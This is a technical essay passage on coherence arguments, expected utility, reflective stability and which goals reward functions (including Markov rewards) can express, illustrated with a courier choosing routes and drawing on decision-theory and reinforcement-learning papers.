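Grace also expects creatures that reform their inconsistent preferences to move towards having goals, and few to turn themselves into twitching robots. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one, and sometimes fifteen, will more probably settle on twelve than come to value one intricate sequence of trades. Once it settles on a rate, it wastes less and gets more of what it wanted.

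The size of this pressure is unknown. Grace points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the arguments may not apply to something with no preferences. They also give a creature no reason to change its preferences if it values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, and really does care which day it is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* separates the question of whether agents tend to become more coherent from the question of how coherent agents differ from others.

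Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, thought the main thing missing was an account of what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser, since the obvious behavioural definition fits everything. In his view, a better argument about probabilities would not supply it. The gym example depends on such an account, because the program has a reason to change only if its inner weights count as preferences.

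A utility function can be useful even if it does not predict behaviour. An agent that already has consistent preferences and probabilities can use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to work out how to choose. Similarly, a dispatcher can use U2 to work out that the courier should take the motorway, even if the courier ignores the advice. The existence of U_π does not undermine this use. A designer who could write U_π down would already know what the agent should do after every history, and so would not need a utility function.

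### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* tries to derive utility functions from a different starting point. An agent faces a scenario, which is a numbered list of lotteries, one for each action. There are finitely many outcomes and at least two actions, and every scenario has the same number of actions. The theorem has two premises:

- Consequentialism: what the agent does depends only on the list of lotteries.
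- Reflective stability: suppose the agent must appoint a successor, who will then face a scenario drawn at random. If some candidate would bring about the same lottery as the agent in every scenario, the agent's appointment must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

The draw of the scenario must not depend on who gets the job. Under these conditions, an agent satisfies both premises exactly when it maximises expected utility and breaks any ties with a second utility function, then a third, and so on until one lottery is left.

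Consequentialism alone allows almost any behaviour, including always taking the first action on the list. Reflective stability excludes an agent that does this, because the agent can appoint a successor that behaves differently from itself. When choosing between two successors, it appoints the first candidate even if that candidate always takes the second action and the other always takes the first.

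The Allais choices show how the main step of the proof works. Suppose an agent prefers gamble 3 to gamble 4 and gamble 2 to gamble 1, and a fair coin decides what its successor will face. In one case, heads gives the successor a choice between gambles 3 and 4, and tails gives it a choice between 1 and 2. The first candidate would choose 3 and 2, as the agent would, and the second would choose 3 and 1. In the other case, heads gives the same choice, but tails gives gamble 1 with no choice. The first candidate would now choose 4, and the second would choose 3, as the agent would.

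| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Tails brings a choice | half gamble 3, half gamble 2 | half gamble 3, half gamble 1 |
| Tails gives gamble 1 | half gamble 4, half gamble 1 | half gamble 3, half gamble 1 |

The two lotteries in the first column are identical. Each pays nothing with probability 0.405, £1000 with probability 0.5 and £1200 with probability 0.095. The agent therefore sees the same list in both cases and must make the same appointment. But stability requires it to appoint the first candidate in one case and the second in the other.

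The rest of the proof treats lotteries as points in space. The argument about the coin shows that an agent that turns down a move in one direction can never turn down a move in the opposite direction. A flat surface therefore separates the directions it turns down from their opposites, and the slope of that surface gives the utilities.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that any action can lead to any lottery. If outcomes were histories that include the agent's actions, twitching could never lead to a history without a twitch, and many of the scenarios in the proof would be impossible. So the theorem does not apply to U_π. Consequentialism also excludes agents like Machina's, whose choices depend on risks they have already borne. Agents also seldom appoint successors. The essay suggests that choosing a thought is a little like choosing who one will be when the next observation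 arrives, but notes that the comparison is loose, partly because thinking also improves an agent's predictions.

### What training might add

Contributors to online forums were still arguing about Shah's point in 2026. Some said that a program could in theory prefer histories in which it runs in circles, but that training would remove this preference, because reinforcement learning usually rewards results and running in circles wastes time and energy. Others answered that this reply accepts Shah's point, because the argument for danger assumes that the agent cares about results. They said that training may well make this assumption true, but that it doesn't follow from the axioms of preference.

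Once the argument depends on training, it matters which utility functions people can train and will want to use. Consider a trading program that copies a profit-maximiser whenever the profit-maximiser would act legally and otherwise makes no trade. We can give it a utility function by scoring 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it. The program could be very good at trading and would have no reason to break the law for a larger profit. In practice, though, it is easier to train a program on profits alone, because profits come in every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

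Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, is more sceptical still of the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, suspects that the usual definitions of instrumental convergence are too vague to have predicted anything. That criticism would apply even to agents that care only about results.

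### From a utility function to a prediction

If we know only that a courier with three parcels maximises expected utility over histories, we can predict nothing, since any route may be part of the history the courier most wants. Even if we add that utility depends only on the three delivery times, we can't say whether the courier wants the parcels to arrive late. If we also know that each additional on-time delivery always increases utility, we can predict that the courier won't choose a road where each delivery is on time with probability 0.7 over one where the probability is 0.8, provided deliveries are independent on both.

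Predicting the choice between the back roads and the motorway also requires knowing the sizes of the scores and what the courier believes. A U1 courier who wrongly thinks that the motorway is clear nine days in ten expects to deliver 2.7 parcels on time by the motorway and 2.4 by the back roads, and so takes the motorway, as a well-informed U2 courier does. If each courier's utility function stays the same from day to day and both learn from what they see, the U1 courier will switch to the back roads after enough traffic jams, but the U2 courier will not.

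## Turning utility functions into rewards and back

Suppose a dispatcher wants a reinforcement learning program to drive as a U2 courier would. The dispatcher has to replace one score for the whole day with a reward after each delivery. This is always possible if runs have a fixed length and each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. But if runs never end, some goals cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards.

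### Runs of a fixed length

To turn rewards into a utility function, we add them up. Write hₜ for the first t steps of a complete history H of n steps:

U(H) = r(h₁) + r(h₂) + … + r(hₙ)

Partway through the run, counting only future rewards still favours the same policies, as it did for the U1 courier. If utility functions are defined over world histories, many of them match the same rewards, because world histories that look the same to the agent can have different utilities as long as their probability-weighted average equals the total reward.

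To go the other way, we choose a reference policy, which can be any rule for acting. Let V(h) be the expected utility of following it from h onwards. The reward for each step is the change in V:

r(h₁) = V(h₁)

r(hₜ) = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁) for later steps

In the sum of these rewards, every V except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V(hₙ) is left. Because the run is over at hₙ, V(hₙ) equals U(H).

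For U2, let the reference policy be to take an old road, on which each delivery is on time with probability 1/2, independently of the others. V is then 1/4 after one on-time delivery, 1/2 after two and 1 after three, so the rewards on a day when all three are on time are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If only the third parcel is late, V drops from 1/2 to 0, so the last reward is −1/2 and the day's total is 0.

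These rewards also rank the other two roads correctly. On the back roads, the expected rewards for the three deliveries are 0.2, 0.12 and 0.192, which add up to the same 0.512 as before. On the motorway they are 0.175, 0.175 and 0.35, which add up to 0.7.

The reference policy need not be a good one, and V need not be an accurate forecast, because every value before the last cancels. Changing the reference policy changes only when the rewards arrive:

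| Reference policy | Perfect day | Only the third late | Only the second late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always late | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| On time half the time | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, −1/2 | 1/4, −1/4, 0 |
| Always on time | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |

The accuracy of the probabilities does matter if utility depends on facts that the agent never observes. The last value, V(hₙ), is then an average over world histories, so wrong probabilities make the total wrong too.

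Bowling and colleagues give a simpler formula for agents that already have a utility u for every finite history. The reward for a new step t after a history h is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is h with t added at the end. This needs no reference policy, but U2 scores only complete days, so the dispatcher would have to decide how to score unfinished ones. Giving them all 0 produces the "always late" row of the table. Another choice is to give an unfinished day 1 until something is late. The first late delivery then has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0. A perfect day totals 0 and any other day −1, which is U2 with a different zero.

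Both methods need memory. With the old road as the reference policy, an on-time third delivery earns 1/2 if the first two were on time and nothing otherwise, so the third delivery alone does not determine the reward. Computing the reward for U2 only requires remembering how many deliveries the courier has made and whether any was late. Other utility functions may require the complete history. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, and so may an outside observer who hands out the rewards. A Markov reward avoids this problem but can express fewer goals.

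If the program discounts its rewards, we can cancel the discounting by dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, the rewards on a perfect day become 0.25, 0.278 and 0.617. This causes no problem over three deliveries, but in a run that never ends, the divided rewards may grow without limit.

### Three kinds of goals for runs that never end

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, a and b, at every step forever. Three goals it might have illustrate how much rewards can express:

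| Goal | Utility function | Rewards that express it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a often, with later steps counting for less | Continuous | Bounded and discounted |
| Never take b | A limit of continuous functions, but not continuous | Bounded without discounting, or growing with it |
| Take a infinitely often | Not a limit of continuous functions | None that add up to a definite total |

### Continuous utility functions

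A utility function on infinite histories is continuous if longer initial segments of a history determine its utility more and more precisely. Wyeth and Hutter define continuity separately for each history. Among all histories that share its first n steps, the highest and lowest utilities must both approach its own utility as n grows. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use a condition that looks stronger. For every margin ε, there must be a single horizon such that any two histories that agree up to that horizon have utilities within ε of each other.

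The two definitions are equivalent when there are finitely many actions and observations. Suppose that no single horizon works for some ε. Then there are arbitrarily long finite histories whose continuations differ in utility by more than ε. Call these histories unsettled. Any initial segment of an unsettled history is also unsettled. Since there are infinitely many unsettled histories but only finitely many first steps, some first step begins infinitely many of them. The same is true of some second step after it, and so on. Following these steps forever gives an infinite history whose finite initial segments are all unsettled, so the utility function is not continuous there.

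Bounded, discounted rewards always give a continuous utility function. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. Two histories that agree for H steps have the same first H rewards, and everything after that adds between 0 and

γᴴ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this falls below 0.01 after 66 steps, and with γ = 0.99, after 917. The argument works even if each reward depends on the whole history so far. Yang and colleagues apply it to reward machines, which use a small automaton to track the relevant parts of the past.

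The converse depends on the kind of discounting. With bounded rewards and a constant discount factor γ < 1, the range of utilities still possible after m steps is at most some constant times γᵐ. For some continuous utility functions, this range shrinks more slowly. Suppose taking action a at step t adds 1/t² to the utility. After m steps, the range is still about 1/m wide, which for large m is more than any constant times γᵐ, for every γ < 1. Rewards that reproduce this function with a constant discount factor must therefore grow without limit.

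Wyeth and Hutter allow a separate weight for each step, as long as the weights have a finite sum. Bounded rewards can then express every continuous utility function:

1. Choose steps m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, each late enough that the range of utilities still possible after mₖ steps is never wider than 1/2ᵏ.
2. Give each finite history a provisional score, namely the utility it would have if one fixed action and observation repeated forever afterwards. (Yang and colleagues use the same device in one of their proofs.)
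3. At step mₖ, pay the change in the provisional score since step mₖ₋₁. Pay nothing at other steps.

The utility of the whole history is a sum of terms. From the second term on, the k-th is at most 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ in size, so we can write it as a bounded reward multiplied by a weight, and the weights have a finite sum.

In 2025, Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematics of agents, was still looking for someone to review the conditions under which utility functions and rewards are compatible. A reply to its announcement suggested that, for agents that respond to whole histories, using rewards is about the same as assuming a continuous utility function. The two are exactly equivalent if rewards can depend on the whole history and each step can have its own weight.

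Continuity limits what an agent can care about, and how severely depends on what can happen at each step. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, study preferences between infinite streams of consumption, using a notion of continuity that treats streams as close if their early entries are close. They show that if someone with continuous preferences in this sense prefers one stream to another, there is a date after which no improvement to the worse stream, however large, would change their mind.

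Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 isn't blind in this sense, since they would give up one unit today for a large enough payment on any later day. Their preferences are not continuous by Andrade and colleagues' standard, because consumption has no upper limit and a late payment can be large enough to offset the discounting. With finitely many actions and observations, rewards have a maximum size, so the same discounted sum is continuous. Later steps then have to matter less and less, but every step can still matter.

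### Never taking b

Let U be 1 if the agent takes a forever and 0 if it ever takes b. This is like Demski's button, except that a single press makes the utility 0 instead of 1. U is not continuous, because after any number of a's the utility could still be 1 or 0.

Bounded, discounted rewards can make "always a" the best policy without expressing this goal. Suppose the first b carries a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9. If the first b comes at step 101, the discounted penalty is only about 0.00003. The agent would therefore choose to take b for certain at that step over a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking b immediately and otherwise never taking it, because the gamble's expected penalty is 0.001. Under U, the certain b has utility 0 and the gamble has expected utility 0.999.

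We can also try a reference policy, such as "always b". V is then 0 after every finite history, so every reward is 0. All policies therefore get the same total reward, even though "always a" has a utility of 1.

Suppose we add up the expected rewards of a policy π over its first n steps, before any division to cancel discounting. By the same cancellation as before, the sum is the expected utility of following π for n steps and then switching to the reference policy. For many utility functions, a late enough switch makes almost no difference. A utility function asymptotically ignores the future if, after m steps, the expected utilities of any two policies differ by less than some f(m) that shrinks to 0 as m grows. For such a function, the sum approaches the expected utility of π as n grows, whichever reference policy we use. Things went wrong under U because switching from "always a" to "always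 b" lowers the utility by 1 no matter how late the switch happens.

Every continuous utility function asymptotically ignores the future, and so do some discontinuous ones. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at every step, and utility is 1 if it lands heads infinitely often and 0 otherwise. This function is discontinuous because no initial segment of the history determines the utility. It still asymptotically ignores the future, because no policy affects the coin and so all policies have the same expected utility.

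A similar problem arises in game theory. In a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, we can check whether players' strategies are optimal by changing one move at a time. *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) gives an infinite game in which this test fails. Two players take turns to stop or continue. Stopping at turn w gives each player 1/w if w is even and −1/w if it is odd, while never stopping gives each player 1. If the first player always continues and the second always stops, both get 1/2, and neither can gain by changing a single move, but the second player could get 1 by never stopping.

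The test does work if payoffs are "continuous at infinity", a condition that game theorists introduced in 1983 and that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show is a form of continuity. Rewards based on a reference policy rely on a similar test, because each reward measures the effect of a single step, assuming the agent follows the reference policy afterwards. An agent that will otherwise take b forever gains nothing by taking a once, or even a thousand times.

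Using "always a" as the reference policy solves the problem. V is then 1 until the first b and 0 afterwards. Taking a at the first step earns 1, the first b after that costs 1, and every other reward is 0, so the rewards add up to U. To cancel discounting, we again divide by γᵗ⁻¹, and the penalty for a first b at step t becomes

1 / γᵗ⁻¹

With γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 37,600 at step 101, and it keeps growing. Bounded rewards wouldn't work with this discounting, since they would make U continuous. But the penalty grows only to cancel the discounting, and without discounting a penalty of 1 is enough.

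The best policy isn't always a suitable reference policy, though. For Demski's button, the best policy is to press immediately, so V is 10 after every finite history. The first reward is then 10 and the rest are 0, so an agent that never presses gets a total of 10 instead of −10. With "never press" as the reference policy, an agent that waits gets −10 on the first day and 20 when it presses, for the correct total of 10. In general, the rewards add up to the right utility if the forecasts under the reference policy approach that utility along every infinite history.

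Bowling and colleagues avoid scoring infinite histories by preferring one policy to another if its first n steps are at least as good for every large enough n. This rule can rank policies differently from U. Suppose one policy takes b with probability 1/10 at every step and another with probability 1/2. Both eventually take b with probability 1, so both have expected utility 0 under U. But if a finite history scores 1 when it contains no b and 0 otherwise, the first policy averages 0.9ⁿ after n steps and the second 0.5ⁿ, so the first ranks higher under the rule.

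Rewards can express a large family of goals, including "never take b", if we don't require the utility function to be continuous. Suppose the rewards along every infinite history add up to a finite total, which is the history's utility. The sum of the first n rewards depends only on the first n steps, so it is a continuous function of the history. As n grows, these sums approach the utility of each history. The utility function is therefore a pointwise limit of continuous functions, which is called a function of Baire class 1.

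Conversely, rewards can express any utility function U of this class. There are continuous functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on that converge to U on every history. Because each fₖ is continuous, some function gₖ that depends on only finitely many steps is within 1/k of it on every history. The agent receives g₁ as a reward once enough steps have passed to determine it, then g₂ − g₁, then g₃ − g₂, and so on. These rewards add up to U. If U is bounded, we can keep every gₖ within the same bounds, so the rewards are also bounded when there is no discounting.

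### Taking a infinitely often

Now let U be 1 if the agent takes a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some rewards added up to U on every infinite history. We could then construct a history as follows:

1. Take a until the running total is above 2/3. This must happen eventually, because taking a forever would give a total of 1.
2. Take b until the running total is below 1/3. This must happen too, because taking b forever from here would leave only finitely many a's and give a total of 0.
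3. Go back to the first step, and repeat forever.

The resulting history contains infinitely many a's, so its rewards should add up to 1. But the running total keeps moving above 2/3 and below 1/3, so it never converges. So no rewards can sum to U, even if they are unbounded and depend on the whole history. An agent's policy could produce exactly this history, so we can't rule it out.

Changing the reference policy does not help here, although it did for "never take b". A policy that tosses a fair coin between a and b at every step takes a infinitely often with probability 1, so V is 1 after every finite history. The first reward is 1 and the rest are 0, even for an agent that never takes a.

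Elekes, Flesch and colleagues (2020), in *Games characterizing limsup functions and Baire class 1 functions*, study a method that does work, which scores a history by the limit superior of its step-by-step rewards instead of their sum. The limit superior is the highest level that the rewards keep returning to. With a reward of 1 for every a and 0 for every b, the limit superior is 1 if the agent takes a infinitely often and 0 if it eventually stops. The long-run average of the same rewards would not work, since an agent that takes a only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on takes it infinitely often but has an average of 0.

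Elekes and colleagues prove that a function is of Baire class 1 exactly when limits superior can express both the function and its negative. Sums of rewards can therefore express fewer goals than limits superior can. But limits superior can't express the negative of this U, which rewards an agent for eventually giving up a. If there is a third action, c, they also can't express "take a infinitely often but b only finitely often" or its negative.

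Discounted rewards can still approximate the goal of taking action a infinitely often. Yang and colleagues describe a method that Bozkurt and colleagues proposed in 2020 for goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For this goal, the method gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ for each a and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁. It gives no reward for each b and multiplies all later rewards by γ₂. The resulting utility function is continuous if both factors are below 1.

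If we let γ₂ approach 1, the score of a history with exactly k a's approaches 1 − γ₁ᵏ, and the score of a history with infinitely many a's approaches 1. If we then let γ₁ approach 1, the score for any finite k approaches 0. The goal is therefore a limit of limits of continuous functions, although it is not itself a limit of continuous functions.

At any fixed setting, some histories get badly wrong scores. With γ₁ = 0.9, an agent that takes a for 50 steps and then b forever scores about 0.995, although it should score 0. Raising γ₁ to 0.999 reduces this score to about 0.05, but an agent that takes a for 5,000 steps before switching to b forever then scores about 0.993.

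## Which goals a memoryless reward can express

Most of the rewards in these constructions depend on what happened earlier in the run. Reinforcement learning usually uses Markov rewards instead, so an on-time third delivery earns the same amount whether or not the first two were late. This restriction matters for Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives at each step.

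If the reward may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis holds for any preferences over finite histories that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. A Markov reward can express only preferences that also meet a further condition, and some ordinary goals don't meet it.

### A fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out what the condition is. Write t for a single step, and t·A for the lottery that starts with t and then continues as lottery A does. (The dot put a new step at the end of a history before, but now it puts one at the start.) Their axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, assigns each step t a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. For all lotteries A and B, it requires that

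p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t))

For example, when γ(t) is 1, p is ½, so a fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B. One of the two has to start with the extra step t, and the axiom requires the agent not to care which one, even if A is far better than B.

For other values of γ(t), it helps to put the axiom in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

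Putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), whatever the futures are. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. For any history h, we get

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some r and γ make this equation true. Using it repeatedly on a history of three steps gives

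u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

If γ is the same for every step, this is the usual discounted return. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after t counts.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds r and γ by asking about histories of at most two steps. Doing a step t twice has a utility of (1 + γ(t))r(t), so dividing by r(t) and subtracting 1 gives γ(t). If r(t) is 0, this doesn't work, and the designer has to ask about t followed by some other step.

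### Steps that raise the stakes

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a simpler version of the Memorylessness axiom that came up with lexicographic utilities. It makes no exception for events that end the run, so the past never changes how the agent ranks the possible continuations. Together with the four basic axioms, it gives almost the same equation:

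u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The factor m(t) can be any positive number. A factor above 1 makes everything after the step matter more, as in the coin game where an agent stakes all its wealth each round. If the agent's utility is its final wealth, heads has a factor of 1.5 and tails a factor of 0.6. Neither earns a reward, and cashing out earns 100, the starting wealth. Temporal γ-Indifference rules out the factor of 1.5. When the number of rounds is fixed, we can divide both factors by 1.5 without changing the ranking, but if the agent can choose when to stop, doing so can change the ranking.

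Memorylessness rules out a factor of 0, which the other condition allows. A step with that factor makes all continuations equally good, so it changes how the agent ranks them. Bowling and colleagues state that the two conditions are equivalent if γ can be any number from 0 upwards, but their proof covers only positive γ.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add two stronger axioms. One makes every factor 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. The other makes utility depend only on the states where a run starts and ends. They suggest the second axiom suits tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score how the athlete performs.

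An earlier paper by Pitis (2019), *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares prospects, each of which is a state together with a policy to follow from there. Four of its seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: the agent is indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that never arise.
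- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans the same way just before and just after its next action.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching as n grows.

These axioms lead to an equation of the same form, with a discount that depends on the state and action. This discount can exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run.

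Pitis illustrates the need for this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down to a lower one but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and four routes that switch paths also have utilities. Matching five of these seven utilities with a constant discount factor gives the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one. But Pitis shows that there is always a problem with a constant discount factor that gives the best policy its correct value, so the errors affect only worse policies.

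### The courier's goals

U1 is already a sum of Markov rewards. U2, which requires all three deliveries to be on time, is not a sum of scores for single deliveries, because an on-time first delivery adds 1 when the other two are on time and nothing when either is late. In a sum, it would always add the same amount. A constant discount factor doesn't help, because it only changes how much weight each delivery gets in the sum.

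A varying discount does help, if the day ends with a step of its own:

| Step | Reward | Discount on everything after it |
|---|---|---|
| On-time delivery | 0 | 1 |
| Late delivery | 0 | 0 |
| End of the day | 1 | none needed |

On a perfect day, the final 1 is multiplied by 1 three times, so the total is 1. On any other day it is multiplied by 0 at least once, so the total is 0.

Information about the past still has to be stored somewhere, in this case in the running product of the discounts. Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who applies the discounts before passing on the rewards. The courier would then receive a single number at the end of the day, 1 or 0, and the designer would have to remember whether any delivery was late. The courier wouldn't have to remember, because nothing it does after a late delivery can change the reward, so it can act as if the day were still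 perfect.

A Markov reward can express U3, which scores only the last delivery, if each of the courier's observations includes the number of the delivery. The third delivery can then earn a reward and the others nothing. If all on-time deliveries look alike, no choice of rewards and discounts works. The first two deliveries must not affect the total reward, so on-time and late deliveries must both have a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. The third delivery then can't affect the total reward either.

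Some goals can't be expressed by a Markov reward even if the courier sees the number of each delivery. Suppose a contract pays 1 if at least two of the three parcels are on time, and 0 otherwise. If the first parcel is on time, having only the second on time is just as good as having both remaining parcels on time. If the first parcel is late, having both on time is better. But under a Markov reward, the first step can only multiply the difference in value between these two continuations by a discount. The difference must be nonzero for the continuations to differ after a late first delivery, so they can be equally good after an on-time one only if its discount is 0. Having both remaining parcels late would then be just as good too, but in that case the contract pays 0. The contract therefore has no Markov reward unless the observations include a count of the parcels delivered on time so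 far.

### Caution and competing objectives

A designer may want an agent to be more cautious without changing which histories it considers better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that this is impossible with Markov rewards and a constant discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, one return is just the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The agent therefore treats gambles the same way under both. (There can be exceptions if we count only the sequences that are possible in a particular environment.)

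A varying discount allows some caution. Suppose an on-time delivery has a reward of ½ and a discount of ½, while a late one has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. With k parcels on time, the utility is

1 − (½)ᵏ

This gives 0.5 for one parcel, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. It ranks days in the same order as U1, but the courier now prefers two on-time parcels for certain to an even gamble between one and three, which averages 0.6875. A Markov reward can express this utility function because the courier's attitude to the next gamble doesn't depend on how many parcels have already arrived on time. Most other kinds of caution do depend on that number, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

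Skalse and Abate also consider agents with several rewards. If a ranking of policies depends on the expected return from each reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce it only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of those returns. This excludes, for instance, maximizing the lowest return. Such an agent may need to work on whichever objective is behind, which depends on what it has already done.

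Constraints cause a more basic problem, because they can violate independence. In a courier version of an example from Bowling and colleagues, driving fast scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and driving gently scores 0 and 1. The goal is to maximise expected speed while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. An even gamble between fast and gentle driving meets the constraint and certain fast driving doesn't, so the courier prefers the gamble. Now mix each option with gentle driving at even odds:

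| Option | Expected speed | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Even gamble | 0.5 | 0 |
| Certain fast driving | 1 | −1 |
| Even gamble, mixed with gentle driving | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Certain fast driving, mixed with gentle driving | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one with certain fast driving is faster, so the preference reverses. No utility function over histories can represent this goal, whether or not it comes from a Markov reward. Like one of Machina's agents, a courier with such a constraint may drive fast when a coin lands heads because it would have driven gently on tails.

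### Choosing acceptable policies

Another way to state a goal is to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If only one memoryless policy is acceptable and it is deterministic, a Markov reward function can make it the best policy by rewarding each action that matches it, much as Shah's version of U_π does.

Sets of policies are harder. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. To see the difficulty, suppose a courier starts from a north depot and a south depot on alternate days, and chooses between road 1 and road 2. The acceptable policies use different roads from the two depots. Because the courier alternates between depots whatever it does, its total discounted reward is a northern part plus a southern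 part. Write V(1, 2) for the value of taking road 1 from the north and road 2 from the south. Then

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

Both sides add up the same four parts, so they are equal. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, so no Markov reward can separate them.

The goal also violates Temporal γ-Indifference. After taking road 1 from the north, the courier would rather take road 2 from the south, but after taking road 2 it would rather take road 1. A discount can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. Adding the last road taken to the state solves the problem.

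Another example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues is a less serious problem for rewards. In it, only one of two policies is acceptable, though they differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Since the two policies always lead to the same histories, Bowling and colleagues don't count a preference between them as a goal.

These examples show that in some environments, no Markov reward can separate certain sets of acceptable policies from the other policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this as true of every finite environment, which is too strong. One counterexample is an environment with one state and two actions, where a reward can make either action better or make them equally good, and there are no other cases.

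### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can follow this instruction without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern what is possible as well as what happens.

Suppose a courier must never enter a place from which there is no way back to the depot. If the town's map is known, a dispatcher can list those places and have the courier lose a point for entering one. The list would be wrong in another town. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task, such as this one, has a suitable Markov reward in each known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. They consider this a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unmapped environments. Modal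 instructions can also be safer. If a simulator underestimates some dangers, an agent trained in it may do better to avoid places from which an accident could quickly follow than to avoid only the accidents themselves.

Their theorem is about Markov rewards, but letting the score depend on the agent's whole history wouldn't help. Suppose a flood has washed away the bridge out of a valley in one town but not in another. A courier who spends the day in the valley and never goes near the bridge has the same history in both towns. Any function of that history therefore gives both the same score, although the courier could have returned in only one of them.

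A utility function over world histories can score the towns differently because the flood is part of what happened. It can't do so if the towns differ only in a probability. Two towns might have the same day even though a blind corner was a hundred times more dangerous in one of them. The function could score those days differently only if outcomes included probabilities as well as events. Pitis compares prospects rather than histories partly for this reason. If an agent risked entering a difficult area but didn't enter it, its history doesn't show what it would have done there.

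### Goals about probabilities

Suppose a dispatcher wants a perfect day to have a probability of at least 0.6 and doesn't care how far above 0.6 it is. There are three motorways, clear with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and as before a clear motorway makes all three deliveries on time and a jammed one makes all three late. The dispatcher is indifferent between the last two motorways and prefers both to the first. With a probability p of being clear, a motorway's expected utility is

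p × U(perfect day) + (1 − p) × U(ruined day)

The expected utility can be equal at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 only if perfect and ruined days have the same utility, and then the motorway, at 0.5, would be just as good. So no utility function over histories fits the dispatcher's preferences.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways to specify goals. They assume that policies are memoryless and that any discount factor is constant. One of the 17 can express some threshold goals by averaging the returns and then applying a function such as "1 if the average is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise".

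By contrast, Subramani and colleagues prove that applying a function to each return before averaging can express every utility function over histories, because we can choose the rewards and discount factor so that each history has a different return. For example, suppose the courier gets a reward of 1 for each on-time delivery, with a discount factor of 0.1. A day that goes on time, late, on time has a return of 1.01, and a perfect day has a return of 1.11. A function that gives 1.11 a score of 1 and every other return a score of 0 is exactly U2. With the same rewards, a different function can express the contract for two parcels out of three. But the rewards now only record what happened, and the function defines the goal. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise goals in the most general of these forms.

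They leave open whether goals that violate the axioms are reasonable. The dispatcher would give up a lot to raise the chance of a perfect day from 0.59 to 0.6 but nothing to raise it from 0.6 to 0.9, which seems odd if only one day is at stake. Makarova and Abbas (2025) point out in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's parts. Their method keeps the threshold separate from the reward. It searches for the highest-reward policy that meets a requirement, such as reaching a goal and avoiding a pit with probability at least 0.5, but it may find only a local optimum.

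If a firm needs at least 60% of this year's days to be perfect, an ordinary utility function over whole years can express that goal, because the year's history determines whether the firm has succeeded.

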